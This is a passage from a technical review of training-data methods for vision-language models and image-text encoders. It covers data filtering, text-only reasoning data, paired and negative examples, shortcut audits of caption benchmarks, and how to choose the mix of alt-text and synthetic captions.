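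| Evian | 70.2 |
| All 300,000 examples | 63.8 |

Evian did better than the single score from the same vision-language model, so splitting answers into parts seems useful. The comparison with training on all 300,000 examples is less impressive, because five-sixths of them contained deliberate errors. Training on the original pool, before the errors were added, gave an average of 70.1. Evian's 10,000 examples matched that average mainly through a higher score on one benchmark, MME. The full original data did better on four of the other five, including ScienceQA (72.9% against 71.2%), so heavy filtering may have left the model with less knowledge.

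When training data was selected only for consistency between image and text, the model scored 68.6 on POPE, a hallucination benchmark, compared with 75.5 for random selection. Jia and colleagues attribute this to subtle hallucinations that the other two checks would have caught. The selected answers may also have mentioned mostly objects that were present, leaving the model with few examples of answering "no". Adding questions whose correct answer is "no" would address that problem more directly than filtering more strictly for accuracy.

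#### When the filter shares the generator's errors

A filter from the same model family as the generator is especially likely to share the generator's biases. In the Evian experiment, the auditing models and the trained model were all from the Qwen family, so Jia and colleagues repeated the training with InternVL2-2B. Evian's selection again did best, scoring 76.8 against 75.7 for BLIP-2's selection. This makes it less likely that Evian simply picks data that suit Qwen models.

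The repeat doesn't show whether an auditor can catch errors typical of its own model family. Qwen3-235B also inserted the test errors, but it was following instructions to change a colour or invent an object. The errors a generator makes without such instructions are ones it rates as plausible, so a related auditor is more likely to miss them. A developer can test for this by having people check a sample of accepted answers, or by comparing the decisions of auditors from different families.

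Filtering also takes substantial compute. Evian took nearly 28 hours on eight H100 GPUs to process 300,000 examples. VIG scoring took about six hours on eight RTX 4090s, while instruction tuning LLaVA-1.5 took about seven hours on eight faster A100s. The scores can be reused, but the time saved in a single training run may not make up for the time spent computing them.

### Text-only data can improve multimodal reasoning

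Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, provide strong evidence against discarding every instruction example that the text alone can solve, even though such examples don't teach a model to use images. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts text, images, audio and video, on data written entirely by a text-only language model. Its average over nine audio-visual reasoning scores rose from 39.8 to 47.5.

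The generator, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote scripts for invented short episodes, describing what a viewer would see and hear. It then wrote multiple-choice questions that required tracking people and objects or combining events from different parts of the script. The model was trained first on worked answers, then by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers.

These questions are solvable from text, but unlike questions with giveaway distractors, they require the model to find the evidence in the script.

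A separate test by Cheng and colleagues suggests why this practice helps. Nine models answered questions about single facts in videos with an average accuracy of 94.7%. The researchers then combined facts that all nine had identified correctly into new questions. Accuracy was only 64.1% on questions that required two steps, so perceiving the facts wasn't the main difficulty.

#### What happened to perception

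Cheng and colleagues measured perception after a related text-only run, which used scripts from a video dataset instead of invented ones. The table gives averages over nine reasoning scores and five perception scores:

| Training | Reasoning | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 77.4 |
| Text only, worked answers | 39.9 | 73.4 |
| Text only, both stages | 49.4 | 76.4 |
| Text only, then a small audio-visual stage | 48.5 | 78.5 |
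| Audio-visual only, both stages | 47.4 | 79.1 |

Training on worked answers lowered the perception score by 4.0 points, and reinforcement learning then brought it back to 1.0 point below the starting model. The final audio-visual stage raised perception above its original level and kept most of the reasoning gain, using about 90% fewer input tokens than the full audio-visual reinforcement learning stage. Training only on audio-visual data still gave the best perception score.

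The transfer from text may depend on how multimodal models represent meaning. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models the same questions with either an image or its caption. Instruction tuning made the models' internal representations of the two versions more similar, mainly in the middle layers. Practice reasoning over descriptions could carry over to images through those shared representations, but Palacios and colleagues didn't test this on the models Cheng and colleagues trained.

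#### How many text-solvable items to keep

None of these experiments identifies a best share of text-solvable examples. About 6% of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data was text-only before filtering, while Cheng and colleagues trained on text alone for whole stages. Their results support keeping text that teaches reasoning, as long as the model also gets enough training with real images or video to preserve perception.

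It makes sense to sort questions that can be answered from the text alone by what they teach before deciding how many to keep. Those whose wording gives away the answer may need repair or removal. Those that teach useful knowledge can stay, perhaps without the image, so that they don't teach the model to ignore images it is given. The suggestion to remove the image follows from how the loss works, and these studies didn't test it.

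Removing too many examples that can be answered without the image can make a model lose knowledge, and a developer who evaluates the filter only on benchmarks like CountBench, a counting test, could miss that loss. Palacios and colleagues define image reliance as the drop in score when the image is withheld, divided by the score with the image. If withholding the image lowers accuracy from 60% to 45%, image reliance is 0.25. CountBench had high image reliance, while ScienceQA and MMMU had low reliance.

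### Answer format

Filtering can also change the format of the answers in the training data. If most questions have one-word answers, the model can learn to reply tersely even when a user wants an explanation. Cambrian-1 (2024) reduced this problem with prompts that state the expected format, so the model can link short answers to an explicit request rather than to any question about an image.

More recent training can reward format directly. Cheng and colleagues prompt the model to reason between one pair of tags and put its final answer between another. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

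R = R_accuracy + 0.1 × R_format

so a correct answer counts far more than the right layout. Because the tests use similar prompts, some of the improvement in reasoning could come from learning this format. A comparison between kinds of text helps to estimate how much. Starting from the same first stage, reinforcement learning on general and mathematical questions reached an average of 44.6, while questions about scripts reached 48.9. Format alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

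In that study, the model could still write good open-ended answers after multiple-choice training. On a task that asks for a natural reply in a conversation, its score rose from 56.7 to 79.9 after both stages of text-only training. Adding open-ended questions to the first stage lowered the final score to 69.7. The test prompt specified the kind of reply required, so this result may not hold for users who give no such instructions.

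VIG filtering can unintentionally change the mix of answer lengths, and the direction of the change can depend on which model is used for scoring. In the full LLaVA-1.5 data, answers to questions with images average about 94 tokens. The average was about 117 tokens in the 70% selected with the 7B model's scores, but only about 66 in the 70% selected with the 13B model's scores.

Changes in answer format may also explain some unexpected benchmark results. When Jia and colleagues trained InternVL2-2B on randomly chosen examples, it scored 38.6% on MMBench, compared with 69.5% when they used examples selected with BLIP-2. On POPE, which has yes-or-no questions, the two models scored 87.2 and 87.1. If random selection had made the model that much worse at interpreting images, its POPE score should have fallen too. The model may instead have stopped giving clear option letters on MMBench. A similar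 problem could explain the MMBench drop after random selection in Lee and Hwang's experiment.

A developer can check for this by counting replies that don't name an option separately from wrong choices. They can then compare answer lengths and formats before and after filtering to see whether the filter caused the change. If it did, selecting examples separately within each format would keep the original mix of formats.

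## Adding negative and paired examples

Filtering can't supply answers that a dataset lacks, so the developer has to add examples. If every umbrella in a training set is open, for instance, no subset of it will teach a model to recognise a closed one. Some of the added examples are negatives, which are questions or captions that don't fit the image. Others are pairs of similar images that have different right answers to the same question.

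### One question, two images

Suppose 100 training questions ask "Is the umbrella open?", each about a different photograph, and the answer is "yes" for 90 of them. A model that always answers "yes" scores 90% without using the images. The developer then pairs each photograph with a similar one that shows the umbrella in the other state, so half of the 200 answers are now "yes". A text-only model receives the same question for both images in a pair, so it gives the same answer twice and gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50% whatever rule it follows. Using the images can now reduce the average loss by up to 1 bit per question, compared with 0.47 bits before.

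VQA v2 applied this idea to photographs, but some questions had no suitable partner. In the umbrella example, if the developer finds partners for all 10 closed umbrellas but only 60 of the 90 open ones, "yes" is right for 100 of the 170 items. A model that always answers "yes" would therefore still score 59%.

Pairing removes only the cues in the text. If an image editor made all 100 partners by closing the open umbrellas and opening the closed ones, a model that can detect editing could answer "yes" for untouched images and "no" for edited ones, and again be right 90% of the time. A blind test can't detect this shortcut because the cue is in the image. Editing both images in each pair, but leaving the umbrella unchanged in one of them, would make the cue much weaker.

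### Questions about things that aren't there

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, argued that models answered "yes" too often because their instruction data contained only positive examples. Their dataset, LRV-Instruction, has about 400,000 instructions written by GPT-4, which worked from text. For most images, this text was a list of about 21 captioned regions with their coordinates, so an object missing from the list was more likely to be missing from the image than with LLaVA's five captions. The negative instructions are of three kinds:

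- They mention an object, activity or attribute that isn't in the image.
- They give a real object the wrong attribute, such as the wrong colour of clothing.
- They change a fact in the caption, such as a name or an event.

Ten annotators checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable.

The team replaced LLaVA's data with LRV-Instruction in the training mixture of mPLUG-Owl, a multimodal language model. On MME, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 55% to 78% when the right answer was "no" and from 62% to 69% when it was "yes". On POPE, accuracy rose from 52% to 86% when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only from 60% to 65% when they were objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The accuracy and F1 score reported for that harder test imply that the trained model still answered "yes" to about 80% of the questions, although half the objects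 asked about were absent.

The new data also had shorter answers and more varied tasks, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the negatives. A separate experiment varied the ratio of positive to negative instructions. With only positive instructions, the model got fewer than 10% of the negative test items right. With two positives for each negative, it got 95% of positive items and between 50% and 60% of negative ones right. With equal numbers, it got 92% of positive items and over 80% of negative ones right. With two negatives for each positive, accuracy on positive items fell to 87%, while accuracy on negative ones stayed in the eighties.

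Equal numbers of positive and negative examples are a sensible default, but the test items came from the same generator as the training data. If users rarely ask about absent things, the best share of negatives could be lower. Later work has focused more on which negatives to add. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* accepts that LRV-Instruction can teach a model to answer "No" to misleading instructions, but argues for data that target each model's own hallucinations.

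*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists negative data and counterfactual data as separate remedies. The distinction matters for shortcuts because GPT-4 wrote LRV-Instruction's negatives from a prompt that asked for "misleading instructions", so their wording may differ from that of the positives. One example tells the reader to observe a beautiful rainbow-coloured sign that says "Le Louvre" and adds "You won't miss it!" A model could learn to reject instructions written in that tone without checking the image. Pairing each negative question with an image that does contain the object would prevent this, because the same wording would then appear with both answers.

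### Hard negatives for image-text encoders

Li and Li's SPARCL builds such pairs for CLIP. It starts with 82,783 MS-COCO photographs and their human-written captions. A language model writes a false version (the negative) and a true rewording (the positive) of each caption, and a fast image generator then makes an image for each new caption. Because the negative caption is true of its own image, the encoder can't just learn to reject it wherever it appears. Replacing distractors in the driving questions relied on the same principle, since each wrong option was a true answer for another clip.

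Generated images can differ from the photograph in ways the captions don't mention. For example, a wide shot of a girl on skis may become a close-up. To reduce such differences, SPARCL inserts CLIP's features of the photograph into the unused positions of the generator's text prompt. It then adjusts the generated image's colours and textures to match the photograph.

Some generated pairs are still wrong, so training uses a margin that adapts to each comparison. Let d be the similarity of the matching pair minus that of the mismatched pair. The loss is max(0, m − d), where the margin m depends on d:

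- If d is below −0.02, m equals d and the loss is zero, because the example is probably mislabelled.
- If d is between −0.02 and 0.005, m = 0.005 × [1 + (0.005 − d) / 0.025].
- If d is above 0.005, m is 0.005 and the loss is again zero.

At d = −0.01, the margin is 0.008 and the loss is 0.018, while at d = 0.004 the loss is 0.0012, so training concentrates on moderately hard examples. The cutoff can also discard correct examples that the encoder gets badly wrong, which may be the most useful for training it.

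The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smaller of the two CLIP models that Li and Li trained. In each test, the model has to distinguish true captions from false ones.

| Training data and method | ARO | VL-CheckList | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 60.5 | 72.6 | 79.4 | 64.9 | 69.3 |
| Plus synthetic images | 62.6 | 71.7 | 80.0 | 64.8 | 69.8 |
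| Plus synthetic captions | 71.8 | 73.5 | 86.4 | 64.3 | 74.0 |
| Plus both | 71.9 | 75.5 | 85.4 | 65.2 | 74.5 |
| Both, with closer images | 74.1 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 66.4 | 75.6 |
| Full method, with adaptive margin | 77.2 | 79.2 | 87.1 | 66.1 | 77.4 |

Scores rose by 8 points on average, but by 16.7 on ARO and only 1.3 on SugarCrepe++. Many of ARO's false captions are odd or ungrammatical, and Li and Li also used 5% of its examples to help choose their settings. SugarCrepe++ is harder to exploit because each item has two true captions with different wording.

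The synthetic positives were essential. In a version without the margin loss, removing them lowered the SugarCrepe++ score from 66.4% to 58.0%, well below training on real data alone, but raised the SugarCrepe score slightly, from 85.4% to 86.4%. This is probably because the encoder had learned to reject reworded captions. That rule works on SugarCrepe, where people wrote the true captions and a language model wrote the false ones, but it fails when a true caption has also been reworded.

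### Preferring the right image

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO) to multimodal language models in a method called Image-DPO. Ordinary DPO trains a model to prefer a good answer over a bad one for the same question and image, but the model can often distinguish the two answers from their text alone. Image-DPO instead keeps the question and answer fixed and changes the image. It pairs an image that fits the answer with a blurred, pixelated or edited version of that image.

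For each image I, let r(I) be the probability that the model now gives the answer divided by the probability that a reference copy from before training gives it. The loss is

loss = −log σ(α [r(right image) − r(corrupted image)])

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and α sets the scale. Suppose the answer to "What colour is the banana?" is "green", and the reference copy gives it a probability of 0.4 with the right image and 0.3 with the corrupted one. If training makes the model more confident regardless of the image, the probabilities might become 0.6 and 0.45. Both ratios are then 1.5, and the loss stays at its starting value of 0.69. If they become 0.6 and 0.15, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and with α = 1 the loss falls to 0.31. Learning that bananas are often green doesn't help by itself.

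The model being trained also helps make its own data. It receives a seed photograph, chooses an image generator or editor, and writes instructions for that tool. It then writes questions and answers about the new images, so any mistakes in those answers become part of the training set.

Image-DPO improved LLaVA-1.5 7B from 29.7% to 34.2% on ViLP, a test with images that contradict common expectations. Ordinary DPO on data from the same pipeline reached 31.3%, and adding the corruptions to its images gave 31.0%. This suggests that Image-DPO's objective helped, not the corrupted images alone, although its lead over ordinary DPO is only 17 of 600 questions. Cambrian-8B gained 12.2 points, but before training it did not give the required one-word answer in 62% of cases, so some of its gain may come from answering in the right format.

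Blurring creates an obvious cue, because the blurred image is always the one to reject. A model can lower the loss by becoming less confident whenever an image is blurry, without making better use of sharp ones. Edits that change the content better test whether the model uses the relevant detail, provided they make the answer false. If an edit removes a chair from behind the banana, "green" is still correct, and training makes the model less confident in a correct answer.

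### False captions that give themselves away

Negatives written by simple rules can be even easier to spot than blurred images. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined tests in which a model chooses between a true caption and a false one. Programs had made the false captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words, producing captions such as "The grass is eating the horse." The researchers scored each caption with two text-only models, one for plausibility and one for grammar. Picking the caption with the higher score beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten test tasks.

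The same flaw affects training. Hsieh and colleagues compared fine-tuning CLIP with rule-made negatives, a method called NegCLIP, to ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs. The table gives the gain in percentage points on old-style tests and on the closest matching part of SugarCrepe, whose false captions are more natural.

| Negatives used in training | Gain on matching old-style test | Gain on SugarCrepe |
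|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| Swapped words | 25.7 | 5.4 |
| Added "no" or "not" | 38.4 | 0.3 |

SugarCrepe has no captions with added negation, so the last row uses its captions with added objects or attributes. Most of the apparent progress came from models learning to recognize captions generated by rules.

To build SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible false captions and manually removed those that were actually true. Adversarial filtering then balanced the remaining pairs:

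1. Subtract the false caption's plausibility score from the true caption's, and do the same for grammar.
2. Place each pair on a grid, with the plausibility difference on one axis and the grammar difference on the other.
3. Match each cell with the cell on the opposite side of zero, where both differences have the opposite sign.
4. Randomly delete pairs from the fuller cell until both cells hold the same number.

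If the true caption is both more plausible and more grammatical in 80 pairs, and the false caption is both in 30 others, the procedure keeps 30 pairs of each kind, so choosing the higher-scoring caption is right half the time. On the finished test, both text-only models scored between 49% and 50%.

This balance doesn't extend to other text-only models. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) audited 17 tests in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*. On SugarCrepe, a captioning model that saw no images during the test scored 82.4%, while the original CLIP scored 72.9% with the images. The grammar model used in the filtering scored 52.7%, but two models from the same family scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and an unrelated language model scored 79.5%. SPARCL's 87.1% on SugarCrepe is only 4.7 points above the captioning model's score without images.

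Some newer tests are designed to avoid the problem. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a language model substitute the words and checks the captions' perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) pair each caption with an image that it fits. An encoder passes an item only if it scores both correct pairings higher than both incorrect ones. A model that scores one caption higher regardless of the image always fails, while random scores pass one time in six. None of the 22 encoders they tested passed more often than that.

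### Checking an added set

Blind accuracy is the first check for added questions. When dividing the questions to train and test a text-only model, the developer should keep both halves of each pair in the same split. Otherwise, a model that memorises the training answer will give the wrong one for the other image, and its score can fall far below 50% even though the pairs are sound. *HNC* (2026) blind-tests models trained on hard-negative captions by replacing the image features with zeros. As with the driving questions, this only reveals text cues that the trained model uses.

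For captions, the developer can score the true and false versions with several language models. The true one should score higher about half the time, both by total score and by average score per token. On SugarCrepe's captions with added objects, Udandarao and colleagues found that the true caption had the higher total score from a Llama model 92.0% of the time, mainly because the false ones were longer. It had the higher average per token only 16.3% of the time, so choosing the caption with the lower average would have been right 83.7% of the time. A result far below 50% is therefore as much a warning as one far above it. At least one of the language models should come from a family that wasn't used to write or filter the captions.

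Altered images need a separate test, because text-only models can't detect editing traces. The developer can train a small image classifier to distinguish originals from altered versions, then test it on scenes left out of training. If the classifier succeeds, the developer can check whether an image being altered predicts the answer. Adding altered images that keep the original answer, as SPARCL does with its positives, weakens that link.

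People should also check edited images for changes that nobody requested. Delisle and Perona reviewed every edited image for added, missing or moved objects and for agreement with the caption. They discarded 511 of 2,287 attempts, or about 22%. The rate was 41% for edits that added or removed an object, the kind a developer would need for paired questions about absent objects.

### Carry-over to natural images

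Generated images have so far added little to performance on photographs. All four tests in Li and Li's table use photographs, and adding synthetic images without synthetic captions raised the average score by only 0.5 points. The VL-CheckList score fell by 0.9 points. Li and Li suspect that visible flaws in the images interfere with learning. An earlier method in their comparison, which trained CLIP only on synthetic images and captions, scored 69.9% on VL-CheckList, below the 73.2% of CLIP without further training.

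Image-DPO brought modest gains on photographs. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.1% to 45.0%. Luo and colleagues report a rise from 12.7% to 14.2% on NaturalBench's strictest score, which requires correct answers across contrasting images and questions.

An encoder that scores well on older tests may still fail to detect small changes in an image. The 22 encoders that failed CompoSET had done well on earlier tests, in which paired images differed in 97% of their pixels on average. In CompoSET, Delisle and Perona kept the average difference to 8%. CompoSET's images are generated, so this is only indirect evidence about photographs. A direct test would use pairs of real photographs of the same scene, taken, for example, before and after someone closes an umbrella.

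## Choosing the share of synthetic captions

A developer who recaptions web images has to decide what share of training examples will keep their original alt-text, which is called the mixing ratio. Synthetic captions usually describe the picture better, but alt-text supplies names, places and the varied wording of many people. In published experiments, the best ratio ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and the test.

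### What each kind of caption contributes

In two DataComp-1B examples from *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, the recaptions describe the pictures in far more detail than the original alt-text but leave out the names it gave. One image has the alt-text "Western Kingbird", and its recaption describes a small grey and yellow bird on a brown branch. The other image's alt-text names a beach in Florida, while the recaption describes a lively crowd, colourful umbrellas and sun loungers. The captioner can still supply a name that is visible in the image, as it did for a café with "Van Gogh" on its sign.

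The recaptions are, on average, nearly five times as long as the alt-text. GPT-4V rated 10,000 examples for fluency and agreement with the image, giving the recaptions an average of 4.14 out of 5 and the alt-text 3.71.

An ordinary CLIP model gave the recaptions and the alt-text similar scores for how well they matched the images (49.6 and 50.4), while Long-CLIP scored the recaptions much higher (89.9 and 10.1). Each pair of scores adds up to 100, so they are probably relative scores rather than separate measures of similarity. Long-CLIP was trained on long captions written by another model and may have scored the recaptions higher because their style resembled those captions, so its result is weak evidence that the recaptions are more accurate.

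### Mixing by probability

A simple way to use both original captions and recaptions is to pick one at random each time an image comes up in training. The model receives the original caption with probability p, called the mixing ratio, and the recaption with probability 1 − p.

Suppose p is 0.2 and the batch holds 32,768 pairs, as it did for most of the training in this study. An average batch then contains 6,554 alt-texts and 26,214 recaptions. The standard deviation is 72, so about 95% of batches have between 6,400 and 6,700 alt-texts. The main training stage used 2.56 billion examples, so each of the 1.3 billion images appeared about twice. An image that appears twice has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of being paired with its recaption both times, so most images never appear with their alt-text.

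Choosing at random also prevents the caption's style from becoming a cue, because the style is unrelated to the picture. Style can become a cue when a developer replaces only the worst alt-text. Thao Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this, using the captioning model BLIP-2 to rewrite captions that matched their images poorly, according to *CLIPS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024). If certain kinds of image tend to have bad alt-text, an encoder can learn to match those images with synthetic-sounding captions. The risk is small, because knowing which of two styles to expect provides at most 1 of the 15 bits needed to pick the right caption from a batch of this size.

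The Recap-DataComp-1B experiment trained the same mid-sized CLIP model at eleven mixing ratios. In the table below, retrieval is the average of four accuracies: finding the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption, each on MS-COCO and Flickr30k. ImageNet accuracy measures zero-shot classification, in which the model picks the class whose name best matches the image, without further training. All figures are percentages.

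| Mixing ratio p | Retrieval | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (recaptions only) | 53.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.1 | 62.7 | 58.4 |
| 0.2 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| 0.6 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| 0.8 | 64.0 | 69.2 |
| 0.9 | 63.4 | 69.2 |
| 1 (alt-text only) | 60.6 | 69.7 |
| Both texts joined into one caption | 57.5 | 43.3 |

Retrieval scores rose as recaptions replaced alt-text, then fell sharply when no alt-text remained. Every tested ratio from 0.2 to 0.9 beat alt-text alone on all four retrieval measures. The study places the peak at p = 0.5, but the average of its four measures is highest at 0.4. Each ratio has only one reported result, and the best and worst averages from 0.3 to 0.8 differ by only about a point, so the exact location of the peak means little.

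ImageNet accuracy never improved when the share of recaptions rose. The researchers chose p = 0.8 for most of their later experiments because it gained 3.4 points in retrieval and lost only 0.5 on ImageNet. The best value of p depends on how much each task matters. If one point of retrieval is worth three points on ImageNet, p = 0.4 is the better choice.

A small share of either alt-text or recaptions brings most of that text's benefit. Raising the share of alt-text from zero to 10% recovered 22.4 of the 33.7 ImageNet points that separate training on recaptions alone from training on alt-text alone. Starting from all alt-text, replacing 10% with recaptions gained 2.8 of the 4.5 points available in retrieval. This makes sense for contrastive training, because a two-word alt-text offers few cues besides the name, so even a few thousand of them in each batch push the encoder to learn names.

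#### Missing names or unfamiliar text?

ImageNet accuracy was only 43.3% with the joined captions, even though they contain both texts and so keep the class names from the alt-text. This suggests that missing names are not the only reason for the low score at p = 0.

One possible reason is distribution shift. ImageNet test texts are short, and an encoder trained only on long captions gets few or no examples like them. Another possible reason is that the encoder learned little from the names because the descriptions were enough to tell the images in a batch apart. In both cases, adding names to long captions would not be enough, and some of the training text should also be short. A developer could separate the two explanations by training on short synthetic captions without names and checking how much of the drop in ImageNet accuracy disappears.

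#### A larger text encoder

The researchers also tried a larger text encoder, which might make better use of long captions. At p = 0.8, it raised average retrieval by 1.0 to 1.5 points across three model sizes and brought ImageNet accuracy slightly above that of the alt-text-only models. Those models used the smaller text encoder, however, so the comparison doesn't show whether the larger one removed the drop in ImageNet accuracy from using recaptions.

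Their figures don't support their conclusion that a larger text encoder shifts the best ratio from 0.8 to 0.6. With the larger encoder, they tried four ratios from 0.5 to 0.8, and p = 0.6 had the best average retrieval. The smaller encoder also had its best average retrieval in that range at 0.6. They had chosen 0.8 for it as a compromise between retrieval and ImageNet performance.

#### Longer test captions

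Retrieval improved far more on long captions. On Urban1k, adding recaptions to the training data raised the mid-sized model's caption retrieval accuracy from 53.2% to 85.0% and its image retrieval accuracy from 50.9% to 87.3%. GPT-4V wrote the captions in Urban1k, so part of this gain may come from familiarity with model-written text. Accuracy also rose from 57.1% to 66.4% on a test of whether the encoder assigns attributes to the right objects.

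### Image generators and the length of the prompt

The best ratio for an image generator depends heavily on users' prompts. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (2023) is the usual precedent for mixing short original captions with long synthetic ones. The Recap-DataComp-1B paper cites it for the idea that mixing keeps a model from overfitting to the synthetic text.

They tested eight mixing ratios by training a small image generator and having it produce 30,000 images from MS-COCO captions. They then repeated the test with longer prompts written by their own captioner. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the overall statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

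| Mixing ratio p | FID, short human captions | FID, long synthetic captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.6 | 27.8 |
| 0.1 | 36.0 | 27.2 |
| 0.2 | 35.8 | 28.4 |
| 0.5 | 35.3 | 30.2 |
| 0.75 | 31.3 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 32.5 | 36.2 |

The best ratio was 0.75 for short prompts and 0.1 for long ones. The long prompts came from the model that wrote the synthetic training captions, so a low ratio may help less with long prompts that users write themselves.

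The best ratio also depends on the measure. With the short prompts, FID was best at p = 0.75, but the CLIP score, which measures how well each image matches its prompt, was highest at p = 0.15. The CLIP scores differed by only one point across all eight ratios, so they are weak grounds for choosing a ratio.

#### Rewriting the prompt instead

A developer can also change the prompts to match the training captions. *i1* tested this with generators trained on different blends of long and short synthetic captions, without any alt-text. It evaluated them on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects with the right attributes and relations. In one version of the test, *i1* used a small language model to expand the short GenEval prompts into paragraphs. In another, it repeated each prompt 12 times.

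| Share of long captions | Original short prompts | Prompt repeated 12 times | Prompt rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Repeating a prompt adds no information, yet it raised the score of the model trained only on long captions from 0.17 to 0.49. This is strong evidence that the model failed on short prompts largely because of their length. The model trained only on short captions got worse when the prompts became much longer than its training text.

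With rewritten prompts, any share of long captions from 60% to 100% gave the same score. The final i1 model therefore trains only on long captions and rewrites every prompt. It scores close to leading models on five benchmarks, which suggests that a current generator doesn't need the DALL-E 3 blend if a language model expands users' prompts.

This result is limited because GenEval may not match human judgement, as the i1 researchers acknowledge, and because they never compared synthetic captions with alt-text. A generator that must draw named places, products or species still needs captions that contain those names, because a rewriter that lengthens "a western kingbird" into a paragraph doesn't teach the generator what the bird looks like.

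### Training on both texts for every image

With a mixing ratio, each training example uses either the original caption or the synthetic one. An image-text encoder can instead learn from both each time the image appears in training.

CLIPS uses two equally weighted contrastive losses, one for alt-texts and one for synthetic recaptions. For the photograph of the bird, the encoder has to pick "Western Kingbird" from the alt-texts in the batch, and one sentence of the recaption from sentences about other images. A third loss trains a decoder to write the full recaption from the image and its alt-text, so the details in the unused sentences still contribute to training.

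The table shows the effect of adding each part to a mid-sized encoder. The first two columns are retrieval accuracies on MS-COCO, and all figures are in per cent.

| Training text | Finding the caption | Finding the image | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% alt-text, 40% full recaptions | 63.1 | 43.1 | 69.0 |
| The same, with one sentence from each recaption | 64.5 | 44.7 | 68.4 |
| Alt-text and one sentence for every image | 67.1 | 46.0 | 69.4 |
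| Also predicting the full recaption | 68.8 | 48.2 | 70.2 |

Using both texts improved retrieval and ImageNet accuracy together, whereas changing the mixing ratio had improved one but worsened the other. But the encoder also processed more text per image, so some of the gain may come from extra training. A fairer comparison would train the fixed-ratio version on the same total amount of text.

#### Why shorter captions can work better

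Liu and colleagues trained encoders of three sizes on recaptions shortened from 128 tokens to 64, 32 and 16. On MS-COCO, 32 tokens, or about one or two sentences, generally worked best. Keeping a random sentence or a random continuous passage worked slightly better than always keeping the beginning, which fits the evidence that encoders can learn to depend on an opening summary.

One explanation comes from work on *TIPSv2*, a Google DeepMind encoder (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Cao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash write detailed captions for 116 million web images. In preliminary experiments, these captions did worse than shorter ones when used alone. They argue that so much detail makes it too easy to pick the right caption from the batch, so the encoder learns less.

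They don't publish figures for those experiments, so the explanation is plausible but untested. The CLIPS results may also have arisen because MS-COCO's captions are about one sentence long, so training on single sentences matches the test. Scoring each training length on both short and long test captions would help separate the two explanations.

#### Alternating long and short captions

TIPSv2 addresses the problem by using Gemini's synthetic captions half of the time and shorter ones from PaliGemma, a smaller vision-language model, the other half. Its image encoder also produces two summaries of each picture. One is trained to match the alt-text, and the other is trained to match the synthetic caption.

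Cao and colleagues compared this design with an encoder that produces a single summary and draws its captions evenly from all the sources. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Image summaries | Captions | Finding the caption, MS-COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Alt-text, short | 72.3 | 80.4 |
| One | Alt-text, short, long | 74.4 | 81.2 |
| Two | Alt-text / short | 70.0 | 84.3 |
| Two | Alt-text / short, long | 76.2 | 84.3 |

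Adding long captions improved retrieval with either one summary or two. With one summary, ImageNet accuracy rose slightly even though the added captions reduced the share of alt-text from a half to a third. Most of the ImageNet gain came from the second summary, perhaps because the encoder no longer has to fit names and detailed descriptions into the same one.

This ImageNet score comes from finding the most similar labelled images, without using any text. It doesn't test whether the encoder has learned class names, so it isn't comparable with the score in the Recap-DataComp-1B experiment. On the version that uses class names, the finished TIPSv2 model scored 80.7% and its predecessor scored 79.9%. TIPSv2's training also differed in other ways, so the captions may not explain that difference.

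#### Captions and hashtags for video

In Meta's *Xray-Visual Models*, synthetic video captions improved retrieval by 6% over users' own captions on MSR-VTT, a video test set. Training only on synthetic captions reduced classification performance by 4% on Kinetics, which tests whether a model recognises human actions.

Rewriting the captions to remove repetition raised MSR-VTT retrieval by another 4% and zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by 0.2%, but the developers don't report that it repaired the loss on Kinetics. They later attribute that loss to missing hashtags. A captioner might describe someone jumping between rooftops without using the word "parkour", while the person who posted the video would probably have included it as a hashtag.

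The developers recovered the lost accuracy by adding a second loss that matches each video to its hashtags. Equal weights for the captions and hashtags worked best, although they don't give results for the other weights they tried. This result supports the explanation that the hashtags supplied information missing from the captions. It also suggests that a better-worded caption can't replace original text that names something the captioner leaves out.

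### Fusing the two texts

Another way to avoid choosing is to have a language model combine both texts into a single caption, as in CapsFusion and in VeCLIP, a method for training image-text encoders. The model could combine the two texts about the bird into "A western kingbird, a small grey and yellow bird, perches on a brown branch."

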